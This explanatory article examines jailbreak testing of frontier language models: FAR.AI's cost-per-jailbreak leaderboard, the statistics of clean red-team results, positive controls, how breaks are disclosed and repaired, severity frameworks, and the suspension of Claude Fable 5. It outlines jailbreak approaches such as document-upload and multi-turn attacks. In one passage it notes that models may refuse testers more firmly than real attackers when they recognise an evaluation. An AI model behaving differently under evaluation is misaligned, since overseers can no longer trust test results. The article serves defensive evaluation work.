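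The prices per jailbreak imply total spending of about $3,650 for the 63 jailbreaks on Grok and about $5,000 for the 18 on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 per jailbreak for Grok's cyber domain alone.

An average like this doesn't quite answer the practical question, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and doesn't know in advance which attack will work. Appendix B of the technical report therefore estimates what it would cost to find the first one. It assumes an attacker who goes through the attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones more thoroughly:

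expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried per success × correction for similar attacks

If s is the share of attacks that pass the quick screen, the average number of requests per attack is 8 + s × (103 − 8). The thorough test uses 103 requests, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an attack at 75% and an 80% chance of correctly accepting one at 85%.

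Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, and one attack in ten passes the screen. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs $1.75. If one attack in 50 proves universal, the attacker can expect to spend 50 × $1.75 = $87.50 to find one. Correcting for similar attacks raises this estimate. If the successful attacks share so many components that they amount to half as many separate ideas, the estimate doubles to $175, because an attacker who misses an idea will also miss its variations.

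These are FAR.AI's estimates by this method:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the second method. The second method marks down near-copies and attacks that only just qualify, and either adjustment could explain the reversal. Which domain is a model's weakest can therefore depend on the method used.

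The launch post also wrongly suggests that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average price of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

#### The lower bound of $14,200

When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero. FAR.AI avoids this with the rule of three, which allows for up to about three successes that the search might have missed by chance. Three comes from −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, where 0.05 is the risk of being wrong. For 1,000 attacks, this means assuming one universal jailbreak per 333 attacks, which gives a finite cost. FAR.AI concludes with 95% confidence that an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists.

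That confidence applies only to someone drawing attacks from the same pool. The $14,200 lower bound is also the same for both models in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It stays the same even if the attacker skips the quick screen and tests every attack on 103 requests, whereas skipping the screen raises the estimate for Grok 4.5 in chemistry from $102 to $719. Appendix B doesn't explain why the lower bound doesn't change, so it is best to treat it as a rough sign of the size of the search, and not to use it to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

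FAR.AI advertises a gap of "more than a hundredfold" between the weakest and strongest models. That figure compares an average cost of $58 for the weakest with a lower bound, calculated by a different method, for the strongest. Using the second method for both still gives a very large gap. The strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

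The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions. When Timm and colleagues varied the quick screen, Grok 4.5's median cost over the five domains ranged from $120 to $925, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from $285 to about $3,300, but the order of the models never changed. The prices also exclude the attacker's time and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and replacing banned accounts, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

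### How well the design supports the ranking

The test left out adaptive attacks because revising an attack against a live model is practical for a few requests but not for thousands of combinations. This omission matters most for the models that passed. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out is reasonable for a minimum standard, but it makes the test much better at distinguishing poor defences from decent ones than decent ones from excellent ones.

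In the podcast interview, FAR.AI's Gleave estimates that a determined expert can break the models from the top two, OpenAI and Anthropic, in weeks. Davies has stressed that attackers become more sophisticated as defences improve, so a minimum standard may omit the attacks that matter against a strong model.

Other tests also suggest that safeguards weaken under persistent attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the source of the multi-turn results for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, also covered older Anthropic and OpenAI models that resisted single-message attacks very well. In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that new tests by Gray Swan had found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse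 weakening under sustained pressure. Neither result shows that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed in July, but both involve the kind of persistence that FAR.AI left out.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and they judged only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. A confident but useless recipe could therefore count as a success. Timm and colleagues reply that jailbreaks stop reducing accuracy as models improve, citing a 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu and colleagues from Anthropic. Gleave mentions an earlier study that found accuracy falling by up to 92%. FAR.AI didn't measure the loss for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers could make the jailbreaks of these models less dangerous, but are unlikely to explain hundreds of breaks on two models and none on the others.

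The testing conditions were not quite identical, although the launch post describes them that way. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three main models in the week of 13 July. It also varied how long the models reasoned before answering. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest level throughout, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level in the first round.

More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, as Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast suggested. The settings therefore favoured Grok and Gemini, so they can't explain why those two did worse. Gemini also had a much lower limit on answer length, but FAR.AI found signs of truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

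The expert-built set depends on one person's experience. That person didn't tailor the attacks to any model or domain, so a specialist on Gemini might have found more than 231 universal jailbreaks. Another expert might have had better ideas for attacking Fable 5. The random search is easier to interpret, because anyone with the same components could repeat it and should get a similar result.

Few people have the components, however, because the public report leaves out the working details. FAR.AI offers the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, who are best placed to check the results. Developers can also train their models on the full version, but FAR.AI says it held some attacks back.

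#### A tester that also works for developers

FAR.AI works for developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The technical report doesn't say which of the four companies have been clients. FAR.AI let the companies correct factual errors before publication but still published damaging findings about two of them, which is some evidence that it doesn't soften its findings for developers in general. But readers can't rule out that it was harder on companies that weren't clients.

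Gray Swan (2026) is in the same position but discloses more about how it handles it. It tests models privately for AI companies, but pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps control of the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. However, it developed 12 of its 17 public benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models. According to iAfrica, one of Nvidia's models came last for resistance to prompt injection, so the partnership didn't prevent a poor result there. Readers will want the same information about FAR.AI, which could easily publish a similar statement and list its clients among the companies it ranks.

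### The developers' replies and later results

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

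Shah is right that the count treats all universal jailbreaks alike. The industry is trying to agree on a way to distinguish them. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum that, much like Anthropic's earlier draft, scores cyber jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four criteria. The most important criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools. A jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro might deserve a low score on that criterion if a freely available model gives the same help. But Shah offered no evidence that the 249 jailbreaks were minor, and FAR.AI's threshold had already excluded attacks that worked on only a few requests.

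Gleave complains that developers also disagree about what is urgent. He says one company may treat a universal jailbreak as a top priority while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". A shared severity scale would make such differences easier to see, though Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all helped found the body writing it.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release and to add a section for open-weight models, which it says it has never needed more than a few hours to break. The July ranking already covers old products. An index by the security company F5 roughly shows how quickly such rankings can change. In F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (August 2026), Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later put Grok 4.7 in third place,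 ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. F5 uses its own attacks and scoring, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would meet FAR.AI's standard, but a buyer choosing between current models would need a new test of each.

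## What a break or a clean result proves

A single reproducible break shows that a defence can fail. A clean result shows only that one team, with the access it had and the effort it made, did not break the version it tested.

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 produced both breaks and a clean result. In July, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks produced a universal jailbreak. But according to a summary of OpenAI's safety report by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

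These results are compatible because AISI had extensive grey-box access, while FAR.AI sent prepared attacks through the interface any customer can use. OpenAI may also have fixed the vulnerabilities before FAR.AI started, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* says the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, repairs the defence and tests it again.

A break has limits as evidence too. As Penligent points out, AISI's findings don't prove that every conversation with the model can be jailbroken. They also don't show how long someone without AISI's access would need to jailbreak it.

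The team must also confirm that the break is real. If a grader wrongly marks 2.3% of failed attacks as successful, as FAR.AI's did in its validation sample, 10,000 failed attempts will produce about 230 false breaks. The team should rerun the attack from a fresh chat, have an expert read the answers, and report how many of the reruns worked. An attack that works three times in ten is still a break, because an attacker can keep sending it.

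### The upper bound after a clean result

Suppose a share p of all possible disguises gets the lemon cake recipe, and a tester draws n disguises at random. Each one fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which FAR.AI's lower bound on cost relies on. The approximation holds for large n, and statisticians have long used it for medical trials in which no patient is harmed.

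*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The actual rate could be zero or 0.5%, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

Kaur also calculates how often a defence with a known failure rate would produce a clean result by luck:

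| True failure rate | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost never |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean run of 520 tries is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a defence that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass the same test more often than not. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Tests of that size can rule out common failures but not rare ones, which may be the ones that matter most for weapons.

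FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 draws from more than 100 million possible attack combinations. That gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work, so some 300,000 working combinations could still exist. FAR.AI doesn't publish the 300,000 figure, which comes from multiplying 0.3% by 100 million.

The calculation makes three assumptions, none of them quite true: that every combination had the same chance of selection, that the draws were independent, and that the test would have detected any universal jailbreak it drew. FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over 23 core strategies, so a strategy with many possible combinations got no more draws than one with few. Its graders also missed some real successes. If the test detected only half of the universal jailbreaks it drew, the bound would double to about 600,000.

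The true number could also be zero, and if there are working combinations, many are probably near-copies of each other.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

The upper bound treats every attempt alike, whether it comes from a beginner or an expert. Kaur's main calculation takes the strength of the test into account by comparing two possibilities, that the defence is unacceptably weak and that it is acceptably strong. It needs two numbers:

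- q1 is the chance that one run of the test finds a break if the defence is weak.
- q0 is the chance that one run finds a break if the defence is strong.

After n independent runs without a break, the likelihood ratio is:

((1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0))ⁿ

A reader multiplies the odds that the defence is weak by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence that the defence is not weak. Kaur expresses the result in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

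| Test that finds no break | q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Evidence for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 3.17 bits |
| Five expert campaigns | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1/7.6 | 2.92 bits |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.38 bits |

In the first row, the team breaks 90% of weak defences but only 10% of strong ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a strong defence as against a weak one. A failure therefore provides log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of evidence that the defence is strong. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, at the rates in the last row, to provide as much evidence.

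The team in the second row breaks weak defences as often as the first team, but it also breaks 85% of strong ones. It is therefore only 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 times as likely to fail against a strong defence as against a weak one. For five independent failures, the ratio is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, so five failed campaigns by this team are slightly weaker evidence of a strong defence than one by the first team. A high attack success rate doesn't make a team's clean result informative unless the team also tends to fail against strong defences.

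On the same numbers, the first team is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as likely to break a weak defence as an acceptable one. For the second team, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.85, or only 1.06, so its break proves that the defence can fail but is almost no evidence that the defence is worse than an acceptable one. AISI may be in a similar position. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, so one more break by AISI does little to distinguish one developer from another.

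The conclusion also depends on how likely it seemed, before the test, that the defence was weak. In the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, researchers at least partly broke 32 of the 34 defences. Taken at face value, that record gives odds of 16 to 1 that a new defence is weak. One clean campaign of the first kind would lower the odds to 16 to 9, so the defence would still be more likely weak than strong. Starting at 16 to 1 is probably too harsh for a commercial product, because the researchers chose which defences to attack.

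Kaur uses the starting odds to calculate how much evidence a decision requires:

required likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (relative cost of a wrong release × starting odds)

Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Clean results would then have to lower those odds to 1 to 100 or less before release. Three clean campaigns by the first team would be enough, while the second team would need 12. If the regulator used fixed prompts instead, it would need 9,204 without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% by the same standard.

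### What counts as one trial

These formulas work only if the trials are independent, and an expert's attempts are not. Suppose an expert sends 100 messages to try to get the cake recipe, changing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because they all follow one line of thought. If the expert starts with a bad idea, all 100 messages may fail for the same reason.

A failed campaign of 100 linked attempts counts as one trial, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05 = 95%, which puts almost no limit on how often such campaigns succeed. Counting the attempts as 100 separate trials would give an upper bound of about 3%. A second trial means running the whole procedure again from the start, with a different person or a new random starting point, and no notes from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the analysis in their own favour by counting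 linked attempts separately.

Fixed prompts have a milder version of this problem. In the cake example, the developer's 500 disguised requests may come from only 20 templates with 25 variations each. If the filter recognises a template, it will probably block most of its variations. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of requests per template, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 500 requests then carry about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends reporting the ordinary bound alongside one from a statistical model that accounts directly for the similarity between results.

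A failure rate depends on whether testers count prompts or individual answers. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four harmful results for 328 prompts, a failure rate of about 1.2% per prompt, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt. Users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

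### Positive controls

A team that finds nothing may have faced a strong defence, or its tools may not have worked. To tell which, the team needs a positive control, a system known to be breakable that it attacks in the same way. Attacking the control also lets the team measure q1. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

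FAR.AI ran the same 1,000 random attacks on several models, which gave it a control. The attacks found nothing on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but produced 18 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 on Grok 4.5, so the tools worked. If Fable 5 had been as vulnerable to this search as Gemini, and the draws had been independent, the chance of finding nothing would have been 0.982¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 70 million.

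But the attacks shared many components. If they were equivalent to only 100 independent draws, the chance would be 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 16%. The 100 is invented, but it shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the attacks being independent.

These controls show that the search could break a poorly protected model, but not that it would find a weakness in a well-protected one. The versions of GPT-5.6 that AISI broke before the launch would have been a better control for the second case. If FAR.AI's attacks had also found nothing on those versions, its clean result on the released model would have been little evidence that the model was free of the kind of weakness AISI had found.

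The developer can give testers a control of the right difficulty, such as an earlier version of the same defence with a hole that the developer has since repaired. The developer can also plant a hole, such as a filter that ignores uploaded documents. The testers should attack the control and the real target with the same time and access, and without knowing which is which. Otherwise they may search longer on the system they know they can break.

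A few controls give only a rough estimate of q1. If a team breaks all three of three controls, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. With q0 at 0.1, a clean campaign by this team can then be counted on for only about 0.5 bits of evidence, far less than 3.17. Ten successes out of ten would raise the lower bound to 74% and the evidence to 1.8 bits, but at 200 hours per campaign, ten controls would take 2,000 hours. Most teams will manage one or two, which is enough to reveal a broken test but not to estimate q1 reliably for a working one.

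Even a good control can mislead if the model recognises the test. Kaur points out that q1 looks higher than it is if the model behaves differently under evaluation. For example, it could refuse a tester more firmly than it would refuse a criminal. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

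### Where the analysis is weak

Kaur says the rates in the table of campaigns were invented to illustrate the formula, so the likelihood ratio is less exact than it looks. Measuring q0 is harder still than measuring q1, because the team needs a defence that everyone accepts as strong. Where nobody can supply one, Kaur suggests using the highest plausible q0, which gives the lowest plausible value for the evidence. With the numbers above, raising q0 from 0.1 to 0.85 cuts the evidence from one campaign from 3.17 bits to 0.58, so someone could make a clean result look impressive by assuming a low q0.

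Kaur is the paper's only author and works for a security company, APIsec. This matters little for the mathematics, which is elementary and easy for any reader to check, but more for the choice of examples and the claim that existing test sets are adequate for common harms. That claim depends on failure rates taken from sparse published estimates.

Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. This headline finding is easy to misread because both results favour the defence. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tries, so a single failure suggests that it is safer than that. This reasoning makes sense for estimating how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer, but it can be badly wrong for a jailbreak test, because an attacker who finds the one disguise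 that works will reuse it instead of drawing more at random.

An upper limit on the average success rate of a tester's attacks doesn't show whether an attack of another kind will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming to a medical trial, where researchers draw conclusions about a wider group from the patients they treated. The comparison works as long as the tester can say which wider group of attacks the sample represents. But attackers, unlike patients, search for a request that makes the defence fail, and they may find one outside that group.

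Kaur accepts this and shows how narrow the groups can be. The prompts in two public test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to messages from real users, by two methods of comparing texts. The messages came from ordinary use, so this doesn't prove that the prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

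### Hours and cost to the first break

If a skilled team breaks nearly every defence, the time it needs can be more informative than whether it succeeds. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. Reporting only that both models were broken would have hidden that difference. Davies attributes it to companies' investment, since more capable models tend to be only slightly harder to break.

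The time taken to find one break gives only a rough estimate of the average time needed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. If the chance of finding a break is the same in every hour, one break after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time anywhere between 1.6 and 237 hours.

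Under the same assumption, the times taken to break two equally strong defences once each would differ 40-fold or more in about 5% of cases. Real times probably vary less, because experts work through an attack in stages. Even so, a second team starting from scratch would add more information than a more precise measurement of the first team's time.

There is a version of the rule of three for hours:

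lower bound on average time to a break ≈ hours without a break ÷ 3

If a team finds nothing in 300 hours, it can claim with 95% confidence that a break would take a team like it at least 100 hours on average. The figure is lower than 300 because the team could have been unlucky. The calculation is also valid only if all hours are equally productive, which is rarely true of a crowd of testers.

How much an hour of testing shows also depends on the harm domain, the testers' access and their tools. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposes questions that every report should answer, including whether time was limited, how much computing power the testers had and whether their resources resembled a real attacker's. In one of the six exercises the paper reviews, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk because harmful answers were easy to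 get there. Their total hours would overstate how well they had tested risks where such answers were harder to get.

In principle, a cost figure can combine labour, computing and model fees, though FAR.AI's prices cover only the model fees. A cost figure can also go out of date even if the defence doesn't change, because a price cut makes the same attack cheaper.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring the computation an attacker needs instead of counting attempts. Counting attempts treats a copied template and a message that took hours of computing to optimise as equal, although the template needs far less computation. The study found that models which look robust by number of attempts can fail badly when judged by computation. Larger models made mathematically optimised attacks much harder but offered little protection against templates. Attackers could also reduce the computation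 needed by developing an attack on a substitute model and transferring it to a larger target. Within a single model, the computation needed varied up to fivefold between kinds of harm, so one overall figure can hide a serious harm that takes relatively little computation to elicit.

Even a huge search for jailbreaks by one method is poor evidence of how long a team with other methods would need to find one. OpenAI says that before it released GPT-5.6, it ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a type of Nvidia chip. The searches may well have improved the defence, but AISI reportedly still found universal jailbreaks in each round up to the launch, some within hours.

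For a buyer or regulator, the hours or cost to the first break are usually the most useful measures when testers succeed, because they allow comparisons between broken defences. If the testers find nothing, the hours and cost are only lower bounds on what a break would take, and they have the same problems as the clean result. A positive control is then the best evidence that the test was serious.

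### What a report may claim

Readers can't check a claim without the counts behind it, and developers rarely give them. In a preliminary review of nine reports from AI companies, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the reports included information on how closely related the trials were.

FAR.AI's wording in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is better because the post limits its claim about the two strongest models to the attacks FAR.AI ran. However, its estimate that a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000 to find needs the same limit.

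Every claim also needs to specify the version tested. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse during its work on GPT-6.2 and adjusted the models' refusals in response, according to thezvi. A clean result for the previous model would not have revealed that decline. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version, the one on sale, resisted attack. AISI could report only the break in the earlier version.

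The results in this table are invented:

| Result | The report may say | The report may not say |
|---|---|---|
| One apparent break that nobody has repeated | "One answer met our rule for success. We have not reproduced it." | "The defence is broken." |
| A reproduced break that answers one question | "Version 4 can reveal the oven temperature. The attack worked in 7 of 10 reruns." | "We found a universal jailbreak." |
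| A reproduced universal jailbreak, found with extra access | "Version 4 can fail. We needed 31 hours, with filter scores and no account bans." | "Any customer can do this in 31 hours." |
| The same jailbreak, repeated from an ordinary account | "A customer who has this method can get seven of our eight questions answered." | "Customers are likely to discover this method." |
| A break, followed by a repair that the team could not test | "We broke version 4. We have no result for version 5." | "The developer has fixed the weakness." |
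| No success in 500 unrelated attacks drawn at random | "At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.6% of attacks drawn in this way would succeed." | "The defence stops 99.4% of jailbreaks." |
| No success in 500 variations of 20 templates | "None of the 500 succeeded. Because many are alike, the upper bound is probably nearer 2% than 0.6%." | "We ran 500 independent tests." |
| No universal jailbreak in one expert campaign, without a control | "This team found none in 200 hours. We don't know how often it would find one that exists." | "The defence withstands expert attack." |
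| No universal jailbreak in one expert campaign, with controls | "This team found none in 200 hours. In the same time, it broke 8 of 10 comparable defences with known holes." | "No universal jailbreak exists." |
| No universal jailbreak after $5,000 of automated search | "Our search spent $5,000 in model fees without finding one." | "A criminal would have to spend more than $5,000." |
| No success in a domain where even one failure in 100,000 tries would be serious | "We saw no failure in 2,100 tries, which cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000." | "The test shows that the risk is acceptable." |

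## Reporting breaks, repairing the defence and testing again

After a team breaks a defence, the developer has to repair it and someone has to check the repair. Suppose the outside team in the invented 200-hour test finds its jailbreak, which uses uploaded documents to get the lemon cake recipe, while the product is on sale. The team and the developer then go through eight steps:

| Step | What happens in the cake example |
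|---|---|
| Reproduce | The team runs the method ten times from fresh chats, and it works eight times. |
| Rate | The team and the developer each rate the severity before seeing the other's rating. |
| Report | The team sends the method to a named person over an encrypted channel and keeps the recipes in its own secure storage. |
| Agree a deadline | The developer promises a repair within 30 days, and the team promises to publish nothing before then. |
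| Repair | The developer changes how its filter reads documents. |
| Retest | The team tries the original method again, then new attacks that rely on the same weakness. |
| Check for side effects | The team asks about orange cakes and lemon icing to see whether the repair blocks legitimate customers. |
| Publish | The team describes the weakness, the time the repair took and what still gets through, but not the method. |

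The report to the developer needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the break: the model version, settings, account type, method and number of failed tries. Exact times also help the developer find the conversations in its logs and confirm which model and filters handled them.

The deadline is harder to settle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that software security researchers traditionally kept a flaw quiet for a few months while the company fixed it. Software makers need part of that time for customers to install the patch. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change a filter for everyone at once, so a few weeks may be enough, although retraining the main model takes longer. The deadline should be shorter if criminals are already using the method. A deadline helps little for an open-weight model because the developer can't repair copies people have downloaded.

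A tester without a contract has little say in any of this. Even FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at many companies, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, but its announcement sets no deadline for less severe ones.

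### Why blocking an attack is not a repair

The quickest response to a jailbreak is to block the exact message or file the tester used. This stops people who copy the attack and gives the developer time to work on a repair, but an attacker who changes the layout of the blocked file can still get the cake recipe. The invented figures below show how a retest could distinguish a block from a repair:

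| Test | Before any change | After blocking the exact file | After repairing the document filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| Original attack with small changes succeeds | 78% | 71% | 4% |
| New document attacks succeed | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| Product refuses legitimate baking requests | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The block would score slightly higher than the repair on a retest that used only the original attack. The important results are therefore in the second and third rows, and the tester has to write the attacks for those rows after the developer has finished its changes. It also helps to have a second person write some of them, because the person who found the jailbreak tends to think of variations the developer has already considered.

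The last row shows how many more legitimate requests the defence refuses after the repair. If bakers send 10,000 legitimate requests a day, the repair wrongly refuses 200 more of them. A developer may accept that for a dangerous subject and refine the filter later.

By the rule of three, a retest also needs about 300 independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the repair blocks more than 99% of repeats of the attack. After 20 failed attempts, the attack could still work one time in eight.

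### How to rate a jailbreak

The developer and the tester can't easily agree on a deadline until they agree on how serious the jailbreak is. The most detailed public scale is the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which Anthropic worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners and published in July 2026. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

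Reviewers add up scores for four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The score falls if only some of the answers work and an expert has to pick them out. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets the method works on. A method that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero.
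- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the method. A public method gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential may score zero.

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, a repair is unlikely soon, or the method becomes more dangerous when combined with other unrepaired weaknesses.

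The developer has to rate a jailbreak's severity again if the method becomes public before the repair, because a jailbreak is more severe when it is easier to find.

The capability score also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became known in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something new. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

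Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for a single finding, but it could lead every company in an industry to leave the same flaw unrepaired. Suppose four companies' models all reveal the cake recipe when jailbroken. If other jailbroken models count as existing tools, each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. All four jailbreaks score zero, no company treats the repair as urgent, and the recipe remains available. FAR.AI makes a related point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, arguing that the security of all users depends greatly on the weakest models within an attacker's reach. Raters should therefore state which tools they used for comparison and separately record how harmful the answers are.

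The Frontier Model Forum's newer draft, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, has similar criteria and the same moving baseline. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. The two drafts define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic gives it for answers that match an expert's or greatly speed up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The Forum gives it for a jailbreak that leaves the model about as capable as one without safeguards. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a moderately capable model could therefore get the top score on the Forum's scale but a lower one on Anthropic's.

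The Forum also gives its lowest discovery score to methods that require special access, such as a privileged account for security researchers. That could lower the rating of many breaks found by outside teams. A tester who has repeated the break from an ordinary account can at least show that the method works without special access.

Both drafts cover only cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a scale that also covers other dangers. One of its four criteria is depth, or whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. CNAS wants the government to assign the ratings because of how the Fable 5 case had unfolded that month.

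### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. A government official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could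 not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

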